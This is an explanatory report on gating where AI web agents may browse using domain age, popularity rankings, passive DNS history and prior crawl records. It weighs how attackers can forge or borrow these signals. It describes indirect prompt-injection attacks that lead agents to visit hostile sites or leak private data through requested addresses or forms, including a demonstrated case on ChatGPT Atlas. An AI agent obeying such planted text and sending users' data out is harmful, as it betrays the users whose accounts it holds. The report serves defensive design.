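# How easily domain age, popularity and web history can be gamed when they decide where AI agents may browse

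## How an agent's web access is gated, and the signals a gate can use

A web agent is a language-model system that opens web pages and acts on them for a user. It might compare flight prices, fill in a booking form, or sign in to a utility account to look at plans. Examples are ChatGPT's cloud browser, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Some pages contain text that an attacker wrote to misdirect the agent, which often has access to the user's accounts and private data. Agent makers therefore put gates on browsing. A gate is a rule about whether the agent may open an address, and software outside the model enforces it.

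One kind of gate limits the agent to sites that look established. A site can look established because its domain name is old or has a clean technical history, because many people visit it, or because a crawler (a program that collects web pages for a search index) has already recorded the exact address. The easier it is for an attacker to acquire these signals, the less protection the gate gives.

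### From address to action

In the address shop.example.com/returns, the registrable domain is example.com, the part that someone registers and pays for. Whoever controls the domain can create millions of new addresses at no extra charge by changing the names before it or the text after it. A signal about the domain applies to all of those addresses.

When an agent opens the address, its computer first looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. The IETF (2024), which standardises internet protocols, describes DNS as a simple exchange of query and response. The lookup itself can reveal information, because whoever runs the name server for a domain can see the names that other people look up under it. A gate that acts only after the lookup may be too late to prevent this.

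The computer then connects to the server and sends a request that includes the path and anything appended to it. The server returns a page or a redirect to a different address. A returned page's text, or a screenshot of it, enters the model's context, the material from which the model produces its next output. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which the agent sends the page content, including any comments and advertisements, to the model along with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking a button, the agent carries it out, and the cycle repeats on the resulting page.

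A gate naturally belongs after the model proposes an address and before the system looks it up. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, documents an example in its fetch tool for agents. If the developer supplies an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations), the tool rejects every other host before making any network call. Ordinary code performs this check, so hostile text on a page cannot change the result, though it can still influence which of the permitted addresses the model proposes.

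### Hostile content coming in, private data going out

A gate may have to stop two different harms, and a signal that helps with one can be useless against the other.

Hostile content usually takes the form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read in order to change what it does. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the help page for Edge's agent, gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients on a recipe page, where hidden text directs it to another site to collect sensitive information. The attacker doesn't need to own the page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists user reviews and third-party content inside frames as carriers, along with malicious sites. Shapira and colleagues tested four agents with the kind of hostile text an outsider could post as a comment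 or buy as an advertisement, and reported attack success rates of 80% to 100% across nine kinds of harmful outcome.

Those agents date from 2025. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that attacks on its current configuration succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine known effective techniques. The attacks and the agents differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure progress. A gate is still useful even at the lower rate, because an attacker can try many pages and many users, and Anthropic warns that new attacks may fall outside its tests.

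The other harm is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can induce a model to request a web address that contains a private detail, such as an email address or a document title. Web servers commonly log requested addresses, so the attacker can read the detail in the log. The data leaks as soon as the request arrives, whatever the page contains. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background, such as when loading an image.

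The two harms often occur in sequence, with an injection causing a leak, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) singles out web agents as particularly susceptible to both. A defence can address one without stopping the other. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, limits browsing to cached copies of pages, so that no live browsing request leaves the company's own network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. A cached page can still contain an injection that makes an answer wrong, but the injection no longer has the most direct way of sending data out.

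An agent can also leak data without writing a suspicious address. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Their test page embedded a frame from another site. When the user asked for a summary, an injection led the agent to copy the frame's content into a form, which sent it to the attacker. A check for secrets in the addresses the model writes would miss this, because the data leaves through the form.

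### Four signals and who can influence them

Domain age is the time since someone registered the domain. The registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com, records the creation date, and a gate can look it up through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP). ICANN (2025), which coordinates the domain name system, made RDAP the definitive source for generic endings from 28 January 2025, replacing the older WHOIS service. DomainTools, which supplies domain data, lists creation and expiration dates among the fields it supports. Coverage is uneven because the registries for country endings such as .de and .uk run their own directories, according to 101domain's *What is RDAP (Registration Data Access Protocol)?* An owner cannot simply backdate the registry's record, but can register a name early and wait, or buy an old one, since a sale normally leaves the creation date unchanged.

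Some services measure a domain's age from when they first saw it in use, not from when it was registered. A domain registered in 2015 but first used last week is eleven years old by registration date and a week old by first use. Many filters also treat a domain as "newly registered" for a fixed period, often about 30 days.

Popularity data comes from top lists, which are published rankings of domains by estimated use, such as Tranco or Cisco Umbrella. A site's owner does not set its rank, but the rankings are based on signs of use, such as visits or lookups, and anyone who can generate enough of these can move a domain up the list. Most domains do not appear on such a list, so a gate also needs a rule for unranked sites.

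A passive DNS record shows which domain names people looked up, when, and which internet addresses those names pointed to. Security companies and DNS server operators collect these records from the traffic they handle. A gate can use them to check whether a name has pointed to machines with a history of abuse or moved between machines unusually fast. The name's owner determines much of this history by choosing where the name points. A clean record means only that nobody has yet connected the name with abuse, which is also true of an unused name.

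Prior existence is evidence, independent of the user's session, that a domain or an exact address was already on the public web. The strict form requires evidence for the exact address, typically from a crawler's index. Site owners can influence this signal considerably by publishing pages and waiting for the crawler to find them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that some leakage therefore remains possible even with such a check.

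Age, popularity and DNS history bear on who runs a site and how long other people have had to notice any abuse, so they are evidence, of varying quality, about hostile content. They bear on leaks only indirectly, through the guess that the owner of an established site is not the attacker. An exact address that a crawler recorded before the conversation began is unlikely to contain that user's secrets, but the record is no evidence that the page is trustworthy. OpenAI says that its check does not guarantee that the content can be trusted.

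### What a gate can do with a signal

The bluntest response is to refuse access. This needs no attention from the user, but if the signal is wrong about a harmless site, the agent can't visit it at all.

A gate can instead ask the user to decide. The user may know why the site matters to the task, but often doesn't know whether it is safe. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking.

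The remaining option is to open the page and restrict what the agent may do there. Chrome's design, as Parker describes it, separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. Google's first release tracked only the second group. A gate can rely on a weaker signal to restrict the agent than to refuse a page, because a mistaken restriction makes the page less convenient for the user but doesn't block it.

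### Rules in current products

Microsoft comes closest to a popularity gate. In the "Balanced" setting, which Microsoft recommends, Copilot works without confirmation on popular, commonly trusted sites and asks for approval on unfamiliar or less common ones. "Strict" asks on every site and "Light" on few. At the launch of the preview, Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) described the Balanced setting as a curated list of sites. It also said that the SmartScreen service automatically blocks visits to confirmed scams, phishing and malware. Neither this document nor Microsoft's description of the settings gives a ranking or threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how far "popular" depends on measured rank and how far on somebody's judgement.

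By default, ChatGPT's agent asks the user for permission before it visits each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user can switch to a mode in which ChatGPT reviews the address and pauses only if it seems unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a site doesn't cover actions such as bookings or payments, which need their own confirmation. In the desktop app, ChatGPT asks again immediately before it sends sensitive information, even to a site the user has already approved, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. For pages that ChatGPT fetches automatically, OpenAI checks whether its own crawler has already seen the exact address.

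Claude in Chrome has the opposite default. Anthropic blocks some categories of site, such as adult content and known piracy, and Claude asks before opening financial sites. On other sites, the main protection is a pair of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). One checks incoming content for injections, and the other checks each action before it runs. Administrators can impose an allowlist, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive one for organisations with sensitive data. For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had stopped web_fetch from following links inside the pages it fetches.

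Google Chrome decides where its agent may browse based more on a site's relevance than on its reputation. When the agent proposes a new site, a separate model that never sees raw page content judges whether the site fits the user's task. Any address the agent writes itself must be a known public one, and the agent asks the user before visiting sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

Perplexity lets business administrators control Comet Assistant's access domain by domain. *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, a help article by Morales available in a copy outside Perplexity's domain, lists three levels: full control of the browser, read-only access, and no access.

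So some documented gates for agents already use popularity and prior existence. These help pages describe no rule based on domain age or DNS history, though either could feed a service such as SmartScreen without the user knowing. Both signals have long been standard in mail and corporate web filters, and an organisation that builds its own gate can buy them ready-made.

A wrong decision by the gate also does more harm in some browsers than in others. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven in early 2026 and found wide differences in what the agent could read and do once a page was open. The agents in Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome were more capable and riskier than those in Brave, Edge and Firefox.

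### Three tests for a signal

**Separation** is how well a signal distinguishes harmful from harmless sites today. Two rates describe it: the share *t* of harmful sites that the rule refuses, and the share *f* of harmless sites that it also refuses. Their practical meaning depends on *p*, the share of harmful sites among those the agent tries to open. The proportion of refusals that are correct is

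*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that one site in a thousand is harmful and that a rule refuses 90% of harmful sites and 2% of harmless ones. Only about 4% of its refusals are then correct, so the rule catches most harmful sites but nearly all the sites it blocks are harmless. A signal that separates harmful from harmless sites well today may also become less reliable, because attackers may not yet have had a reason to game it.

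**Forging cost** is the money, waiting time and risk of discovery involved in giving a harmful site the signal. It is informative only when compared with what the attack earns and how often the attacker can reuse the result. A domain that costs a few hundred dollars to make presentable is expensive for one attempt on one user, but cheap if it works on thousands of users before anyone blocks it.

**Borrowing** means using a site that already has the signal, so the attacker doesn't have to forge it. The attacker might post a comment on a busy forum, rent a page from a large hosting service, or alter a legitimate site without its owner's consent. A link that starts on a trusted domain and redirects elsewhere has a similar effect, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for calling lists of trusted sites incomplete. Making domain age harder to fake would not help against a hostile comment on a twenty-year-old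 forum, because the forum's age is real. Borrowing is somewhat harder when the aim is exfiltration, because the attacker must also be able to read the data where it arrives. They can do that in a public comment thread, but normally not in another company's server log.

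## The case for distrusting new domains and domains with a bad DNS record

Spam, phishing and malware all need domain names that work for long enough to reach victims. Defenders block these names once they notice them, so a large operation goes through names quickly, and most of the ones it uses are new. It also tends to put new names on machines it has used before, because IP addresses cost much more than names. A defender who distrusts young domains, and domains that share machines with known abuse, is betting that attackers can't drop both habits and still work at scale. Attackers can let names age before using them, or avoid the DNS patterns that detectors look for, but this adds to the cost of every name.

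This argument comes from organizations that run or protect the DNS, including registries, security firms, and companies that filter DNS lookups for their customers. Most of the recent figures come from firms that sell such filters.

### How quickly abusive domains disappear

Foremski and Vixie (2018), in *The modality of mortality in domain names*, followed 23.8 million domains through their first week of use. Both worked at Farsight Security, which collected passive DNS data from sensors around the world. When the sensors first detected a domain, their system checked it 20 times over slightly more than seven days. Each check tested whether the registry still listed the domain, whether the domain's own name server still recognised it, and whether any of three blocklist providers had listed it. Foremski and Vixie counted a domain as dead if it failed any test.

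Within the week, 9.3% of the new domains were blocklisted, removed at the registry level or taken down by their DNS hosting company. For half of them, this happened within 4 hours and 16 minutes, and for about 63%, within a day. Blocklisting came first for 6.7% of all new domains, removal at the registry level for 2.5%, and takedown by the DNS hosting company for 0.2%. Most blocklist entries appeared in under an hour, while the median removal at the registry level took just over three days.

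The four-hour median describes only the domains that died, and more than 90% of newly observed domains survived the week. *DarkDNS* (2024), a study of very short-lived domains, wrongly cites Foremski and Vixie for the claim that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours. Foremski and Vixie had themselves expected a much higher death rate than they found.

The death rate of new domains depended heavily on their ending, which a rule based on age alone ignores. Under .com, 5.8% died in the first week. Newer generic endings, such as .xyz and .top, had about three times the death rate of older ones, and the rate exceeded 65% under .date and .cricket. Five country endings that gave names away at the time, including .tk and .ml, averaged 18.7%, while most country endings used mainly by the country's own residents stayed below 5%. Foremski and Vixie link the difference to price.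 Many of the newer endings cost less than a dollar, which suits disposable use and leaves registrars little money to deal with abuse.

More recent data also show that threat-related domains are often short-lived. According to *The Cybercrime Machine* (2026) by Infoblox, a DNS security company, 44% of the threat-related domains it observed were active for a single day, and 88% appeared in only one customer's network. Domains seen in only one network are a problem for blocklists, because hardly anyone can report them before they do harm. This is one of the better arguments for using domain age, which doesn't require an earlier victim.

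### What a registration can reveal

Age can't distinguish a malicious new domain from a legitimate new one. In *PREDATOR*, Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence available at registration, before the domain has any visitors or content. They reasoned that criminals buy domains in bursts and choose similar names because they need many domains to make a profit and to replace blocked ones. In Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm*, Nick Feamster, one of the researchers, described the underlying intuition that malicious actors use online resources differently from legitimate ones.

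PREDATOR uses 22 features to identify malicious domains at registration. The Domains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016), quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists registration by the hundreds, variations on a single name, random-looking names and names with digits. In a test on five months of .com and .net registration logs, covering 12.8 million domains, PREDATOR detected 70% of the malicious domains, typically days or weeks before they appeared on DNS blocklists, and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the harmless ones.

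At those rates, the share of PREDATOR's flags that are correct depends on how common malicious domains are. If 1.27% of new domains are malicious, as one published estimate puts it, the formula in the previous section gives a share of about 72%. If only 0.1% are malicious, the share falls to about 17%. Refusing every new domain would catch all the malicious ones, but at the 1.27% estimate nearly 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes. The details of a registration are therefore much better evidence than its date.

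But these details mostly describe bulk buyers. Someone who registers a single domain with a sensible name leaves no burst of registrations to detect. The 30% that PREDATOR misses may include many such buyers, but the published rates don't show whether it does.

Registries are in the most direct position to predict malicious intent at registration because they see every registration under their top-level domain. *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* (Desmet) describes research on making such predictions for .eu. The research starts from the hypothesis that malicious actors register domains in bulk over long periods. If a registry correctly predicts abuse and acts before the domain goes live, it protects every visitor, and AI agents don't need to block the domain themselves.

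### Why published rates run from 0.1% to 70%

The 1.27% estimate comes from *Newly Registered Domains*, published in August 2019 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. At the time, the company's systems identified about 200,000 newly registered domains a day. Its web filter classed 1.27% of them as malicious, meaning they were involved in malware, phishing or the remote control of infected machines. *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) repeated the number, so it can look more recent than it is.

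In the same 2019 article, Unit 42 also says that more than 70% of new domains are "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". This wider count is higher mostly because it includes parked domains (placeholders, often filled with advertisements), pages with too little content to judge, sites the filter rates as questionable or high-risk, and adult and gambling sites. An ordinary new domain can easily fall into one of these groups. *From .academy to .zone*, a 2015 study of domain endings that were new at the time, examined the domains that returned some kind of content. Over 45% were speculative, nearly 40% were defensive (bought mainly to keep the name from others), and less than 15% hosted a site of their own.

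Some parked pages are harmful because their advertising networks send visitors to scams or malware. But counting every parked page as a threat avoided would greatly overstate what a gate achieves. The large number of empty domains supports the more modest claim that a user loses little when an agent can't open one.

Infoblox's rates fall between Unit 42's two. Infoblox's *2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report* (2025) classed 25.1% of 100.8 million newly observed domains as malicious or suspicious. Its *2026 Threat Landscape Report* (2026) put the figure at 27 million out of 120 million, or 22.5%, so the share fell even though the number of bad domains rose. The rate also varies with the label used for a single report, as the press release for the 2026 report gives "nearly 25 percent" for domains of high or critical risk.

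Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* (October 2022) reports the lowest rate. Its detector, which looks for specific threats, scans 2.6 million domains a day and flags about 2,300 of them, or 0.09%.

| Source | Which new domains | What counts as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2022 | First seen in DNS traffic | Flagged by the company's detector | 0.09% |
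| Unit 42, 2019 | Recently registered | Malware, phishing, control of infected machines | 1.27% |
| Foremski and Vixie, 2018 | First seen in DNS traffic | Blocklisted or removed within a week | 9.3% |
| Infoblox, 2026 | First seen in DNS traffic | Malicious or suspicious | 22.5% |
| Unit 42, 2019 | Recently registered | Malicious, suspicious, parked, thin, adult or gambling | over 70% |

The denominators also differ. Farsight's sensors supplied about 155,000 new domains a day in 2018, and Infoblox's annual total works out to about 330,000 a day. Unit 42's 2.6 million is so much larger that the companies are probably not counting the same thing.

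For comparison, the filter in Unit 42's 2019 article classed 0.07% of the 10,000 most popular domains on Alexa's list as malicious, so new domains were about 18 times as likely to receive that label. This doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the comparison domains were also among the most visited in the world. A fair test would compare new domains with ordinary older ones, but Unit 42 didn't report that comparison.

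These percentages are the share of new domains that are bad. They differ from *t* in the previous section, which is the share of harmful sites that a rule would refuse. For an age rule, *t* is the share of harmful sites that are new. If 1% of new domains were malicious, new domains could still account for most attacks or very few, depending on how often attackers use older sites. The percentages also count every domain equally, although an agent will never encounter most of them.

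### Waiting periods

A waiting period can be useful even if most new domains are harmless, as long as the bad ones tend to show signs of abuse early. The gate blocks a domain for its first hours or days, which gives blocklist operators and registrars time to act before agents can visit it.

Foremski and Vixie recommend blocking new domains for a few hours or days, or for a week for maximum protection. They note that blocklists need time to react, and that the lists they checked had missed 26% of the domains that registries or registrars quickly removed. Vixie had also campaigned for a "cooling off" period of up to a week for new registrations themselves, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2018).

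Their data suggest that a wait of just over four hours would outlast half of the early deaths, and a one-day wait about 63%. A week would outlast all of them, but only because the measurements stopped there.

Palo Alto Networks advises a much longer wait of 32 days, as Liu and colleagues report. Part of the difference arises because Foremski and Vixie count from the first time anyone looks up the domain, while the 32 days start at registration. In Unit 42's 2022 data, domains flagged as malicious began to carry traffic 5.57 days after registration on average, so a seven-day block that started at registration would often end soon after the attack began. The same detector found 152 domains that had stayed dormant for more than a year, and neither a seven-day nor a 32-day block from registration would stop those. A block that starts at first use would stop them, at least for a while, but it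 is harder to run because it needs a passive DNS feed with wide enough coverage to detect the first use.

The best length of time to distrust a new domain probably also depends on the domain's ending. *DarkDNS* cites 2022 research by Affinito and colleagues, which found that domains under .xyz and .icu came down within a few days, while those under .top lasted longer.

Every waiting period blocks some harmless sites, such as those of newly opened shops. It is also less effective against an attack aimed at one organisation, because if nobody else visits the domain, its record may still be clean when the wait ends.

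### Notos, which judges a domain by its neighbours

Passive DNS provides evidence that a domain's age doesn't, such as which machines the domain has used and which other domains have used those machines. *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2010) describes Notos, a system that uses this evidence to score a domain from 0 (probably malicious) to 1 (probably legitimate) in four steps.

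1. Notos builds a history. The researchers recorded DNS answers at two servers of a large American internet provider with 1.4 million users, and added data from an exchange that pools DNS traffic from many networks. In 68 days during 2009 they collected 27.4 million distinct pairings of a name with an address.
2. For the domain in question, Notos retrieves the addresses that it and its related names have pointed to. It then retrieves the other names that have pointed to the same networks.
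3. It calculates 41 features from this material. Eighteen describe the networks, such as how many countries and organisations the addresses belong to. Seventeen describe the neighbouring names, because one company's names tend to look alike while a spam campaign's names often look random. Six count direct evidence of abuse, such as malware that contacted the domain or addresses on a blocklist.
4. It compares the domain with five known types of service, including very popular sites and content delivery networks (which serve copies of sites from many places), and with clusters of domains that already have labels. A decision-tree classifier combines the results with the evidence of abuse to produce the score.

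The fourth step needs examples of good and bad domains. The researchers took the bad ones from public blocklists and from malware they ran in a controlled environment. They used the 500 most popular domains on Alexa's list as the good ones, reasoning that a malicious domain may become popular but doesn't stay popular. They then repeated the test with longer lists of good domains.

| Domains treated as legitimate | Malicious domains detected | Legitimate domains wrongly flagged |
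|---|---|---|
| Alexa top 500 | 96.8% | 0.38% |
| Alexa top 10,000 | 93.6% | 0.4% |
| Alexa top 100,000 | 80.6% | 0.6% |

The first row appears in the paper's abstract, but the third is more relevant to a web agent, which has to visit the sites of small businesses and local clubs as well as Google. Professional operators run the top 500 sites on stable networks, so they are easy to tell apart from a botnet. With the top 100,000, detection fell by 16 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the longer list included less reputable sites, and about 5% of its domains had been on a blocklist at some point. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been correct. Even the longer list leaves out the many small sites that nobody ranks.

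Notos also did well on data from after its training period, which is better evidence than a test on part of the same dataset. The researchers trained it on data up to 31 July 2009 and had it score 250,000 new DNS records from the following day. It gave low scores to 10,294 domains, and 77.6% of those appeared on at least one public blocklist within 60 days. It flagged some domains in the Zeus botnet, which stole banking details, two to eight weeks before the blocklists did. The researchers could not confirm that the other 22.4% were malicious, though they suspected many of them. With a stricter threshold of 0.15, Notos would still have flagged almost all the confirmed domains but very few of the doubtful ones.

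Notos is weakest on domains with little or no history. If an attacker buys both new domain names and new IP addresses, and uses neither for anything else, Notos has nothing to compare. The researchers thought this unlikely because the older IPv4 addresses were running out, but they acknowledged that the newer and far more plentiful IPv6 addresses could become a problem. Notos can also mark down innocent sites, as it did with the Gold's Gym website because the site's host also served many malicious domains.

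### EXPOSURE, which looks at how people query a domain

Bilge, Kirda and colleagues (2011), in *EXPOSURE*, tried to avoid this dependence on a known bad neighbourhood. Their system uses 15 features. Four describe how the number of lookups changes over time, and four describe the answers, such as the number of addresses and countries. Five concern the time to live, which sets how long other computers may reuse an answer. The last two measure how many digits the name contains and how much of it is a dictionary word.

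The time features did the most to reduce errors. To calculate them, EXPOSURE counts the lookups for each hour and scales the counts by their maximum. For each hour *h* it then compares the average of the eight hours before, *P*⁻(*h*), with the average of the eight hours after, *P*⁺(*h*):

*d*(*h*) = |*P*⁻(*h*) − *P*⁺(*h*)|.

Each hour, the system adds *d*(*h*) − 0.1 to a running total, and it records a change in behaviour when the total exceeds 0.4. A domain that suddenly becomes busy and then falls silent shows two such changes, which is typical of a disposable name. An established site shows many smaller changes over months.

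The time to live matters because attackers often run their services on hijacked home computers, which can go offline at any moment. They set short times to live so that they can quickly send visitors to another machine. Content delivery networks do the same, so this feature is useful only alongside other features.

Bilge and colleagues trained the decision tree in their system, EXPOSURE, on about 3,500 malicious and 3,000 benign domains. In cross-validation, where the tree classifies examples held back from its training, it detected 98.5% of the malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the benign ones. They also tested EXPOSURE on a malware list not used in training. The monitored networks had looked up 216 of the list's domains, 211 of them often enough to analyse, and EXPOSURE flagged all 211.

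The researchers then ran EXPOSURE on two and a half months of DNS traffic, about 100 billion queries for 4.8 million domains. They excluded 4.5 million domains that had each received fewer than 20 queries, too few for the time features. EXPOSURE flagged 17,686 of the remaining 300,000. A check against site-rating services suggested that about 7.9% of the flagged domains were harmless, and a manual check of 50 found three harmless ones (6%). These percentages are higher than the 0.9% above because they measure the share of flagged domains that were harmless.

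For a gate that decides where agents may browse, the 4.5 million domains that EXPOSURE did not classify matter more than any of its error rates. They made up about 94% of the domains in its data, and a domain prepared for a few victims would normally be among them. A domain also has to receive 20 queries before EXPOSURE can classify it, so the first visitors get no protection.

There is less evidence that EXPOSURE detects malicious domains early than there is for Notos. In a two-week trial at an internet provider with 30,000 customers, it found 3,117 malicious domains that were not in its training data. Of these, 2,821 were machine-generated names belonging to a single operation. Security companies reported five of the others as malicious a month later.

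### Later systems

Notos and EXPOSURE relied mainly on traffic near the user. *Detecting Malware Domains at the Upper DNS Hierarchy* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2011) then introduced Kopis, which monitors the upper levels of the DNS and so can detect patterns in how networks all over the world look up a name.

Commercial systems now combine registration data with observed use. In May 2021, Palo Alto Networks launched a detector that checks domains at registration. Unit 42's reason was that attacks are often so short that detection based on use comes too late for the first victim. The company later added the system that scans 2.6 million domains a day, because the first one couldn't detect signs that appear only after registration, and because many country registries don't publish their new domains. The newer system uses separate models for registration records, DNS behaviour and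 the wording of host names.

After 30 days, Palo Alto Networks or another security vendor had confirmed 37% of the domains that the newer system flagged. The system flagged those domains an average of 4.79 days before any vendor on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. These figures don't show how many of the other 63% were false alarms and how many were attacks that nobody else noticed. That uncertainty is tolerable for a warning, but it makes a flag weak grounds for refusing a page outright.

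### Applying this to web agents

Most of these companies' advice is about networks in general, but it applies to agents with little change, because an agent's browser looks up domain names the same way any other program does. If the agent's operator sends those lookups through a filtering DNS service, the filter applies to the agent too.

In their survey of agent security, Kim and colleagues criticise current access rules for agents as ad hoc and inconsistent, and say that deployments lack policies that adapt as tasks and levels of trust change. They credited none of the three open-source web agents they examined with access control. Reputation scores might help fill this gap. A hand-made list of permitted sites goes out of date unless someone maintains it, whereas a reputation service can score a domain that the developer has never heard of and revise the score daily.

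A gate for agents should check the registrable domain against stored records and treat a missing record as a result in its own right. It should not follow the Notos paper's suggestion to deliberately look up a domain that has no history in order to create a record. If an injection has put private data into the domain name, that lookup would leak the data.

Antonakakis and colleagues didn't intend a low score to be decisive. In their example, a link to a low-scoring domain counts against an email, but the spam filter may still accept the email if everything else about it looks harmless. An agent could similarly respond to a low score by asking the user, or by opening the page with fewer permissions.

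### What the labels leave out

Every detection rate in these studies depends on a list of domains already identified as malicious. Antonakakis and colleagues note that blocklists are never complete, and Bilge and colleagues note that their system is not trained on kinds of attack that analysts have not yet encountered. The studies therefore measure how well a signal finds attackers like those already caught.

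A study that uses blocklists to label domains as harmful can greatly overstate how well an age rule works. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocklists contain half of all harmful domains, and that an age rule stops 90% of the listed ones but only 30% of the others. The study would report that the rule stops 90% of harmful domains, when it actually stops 60%. Real studies are likely to err in the same direction, because an attacker who takes the trouble to age a domain is probably also better at staying off blocklists.

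In EXPOSURE, Bilge and colleagues assumed that domains more than a year old were benign. They used such domains as benign examples in training and removed 45,000 of them from the main dataset, so EXPOSURE's accuracy can't show that old domains are safe. When they checked those 45,000 against several rating services, only 40 had a bad report. This is mild evidence in favour of old domains, but the rating services cover only abuse that someone has noticed.

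Bilge and colleagues also excluded most borrowed sites. For two of their sources of malicious domains, they kept a domain only if more than 75% of the host names under it had bad reports. This was a sensible way to avoid labelling a whole hosting service malicious because of one bad customer. But it removed many cases in which an attacker uses part of a legitimate domain, so we can infer little about those cases from the 98.5% detection rate.

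Most of the blocklist entries that Foremski and Vixie recorded came less than an hour after a domain's first use, which leaves little time for a victim to complain and an analyst to investigate. Some probably came from automated rules that treat new domains as suspicious. If so, a study that finds new domains on blocklists is partly measuring the blocklists' own rules.

Notos and EXPOSURE learned from lists of spam, phishing, malware and botnets compiled more than a decade before web agents existed. Modern lists cover more, but a page whose only harmful content is text addressed to an agent contains no malware and asks no human for a password. Unless someone reports the page for that text, it counts as harmless in these detectors' training data.

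## The case for trusting popular sites

Domain age and DNS history help a gate detect the habits of attackers. Popularity instead suggests that somebody respectable runs the site. A site with many real visitors is usually valuable to its owner, who would lose money or reputation if it became known for scams. The owner can probably afford staff to remove hostile content. Many users and security companies also look at the site, so somebody is likely to notice a problem soon.

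Nadji and colleagues defended their allowlist of the 10,000 most popular domains on Alexa's list by arguing that an attacker could get past it only by taking over a popular site. Rweyemamu, Lauinger and colleagues (2019) quote this defence in *Getting Under Alexa's Umbrella*. It fails if attackers can get their own domains onto the list, and Rweyemamu and colleagues did so with domains that had no real visitors.

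The same experiment gave some direct evidence that a rank brings scrutiny. The researchers logged every web request to their nearly empty test sites. Unranked control domains received none, while a domain they kept at about rank 200,000 on Alexa received an average of 35 a day. Crawlers from the networks of McAfee and Cisco, which both sell security products, arrived within two days, but those from Symantec and Trend Micro took more than five weeks. Other crawlers were apparently looking for security holes, so a rank also attracts attackers.

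### What each list counts

Nobody can count every visit to every website, so each publisher ranks domains by something it can observe.

| List | What determines the rank | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Visits by users of a browser extension, or counts from a script on the site | Retired |
| Quantcast | Visitors in the United States | Discontinued in 2020 |
| Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX) | Pages loaded by Chrome users who share their history | Monthly |
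| Cisco Umbrella | DNS lookups through Cisco's servers | Daily |
| Cloudflare Radar | DNS lookups through Cloudflare's public server | Top 100 daily, the rest weekly |
| Majestic | Links from other sites | Daily |
| Tranco | Average of other lists over 30 days | Daily |

Most of the older research used Amazon's Alexa ranking. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *TRANCO*, explain that it combined the number of visitors with the pages they viewed. Alexa said its panel had millions of members, but the researchers found only Alexa's own browser extension reporting traffic, and estimated that the extension had at most a million users. Alexa warned that ranks below 100,000 were not statistically meaningful. According to Xie and Li, in *Crawling to the Top*, the company retired the list on 1 May 2022, though its download file kept updating until 2023.

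CrUX is the only remaining list in the table that measures web visits directly. *Toppling Top Lists* (Ruth, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google compiles it from data on Chrome users who have agreed to sync their browsing history and share usage statistics. Google counts completed page loads and leaves out frames embedded in other pages. It publishes only each site's rank bracket, such as the top 1,000 or the top 10,000.

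DNS lists cover more people but also count many lookups that don't come from browsing, such as a television checking for an update. Cisco's list ranks any name that people or machines look up, including mistyped names and the internal names of company computers. When Le Pochat and colleagues visited the names on the list in May 2018, only 49% returned a working page.

Caching also distorts DNS counts, because a sensor further up the system records only the lookups that a DNS server couldn't answer from memory. In *Evaluating design decisions and bias resistance for passive DNS-based domain rankings*, Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues built an experimental ranking from European DNS data and corrected for caching by multiplying each count by the record's time to live. After they also removed names that didn't belong to websites, traffic fell from the top sites to the rest in a pattern close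 to that in Chrome data. Without that filter, name servers, which nobody browses, dominated the top of the ranking.

Cloudflare ranks only the top 100 domains individually and groups the rest into brackets, up to the top million. In autumn 2025, domains that controlled the Aisuru botnet, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers, cameras and similar devices, reached first and third place. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the ranking simply measured the volume of lookups and that the company was making it smarter. Counting distinct addresses instead of lookups might not have kept the domains out, because the infected devices were spread across many homes and businesses.

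Majestic, a company that sells data on web links, measures links rather than visits. It crawls the web over 120 days and counts how many blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses contain at least one page that links to a domain, so a thousand links from one server count once.

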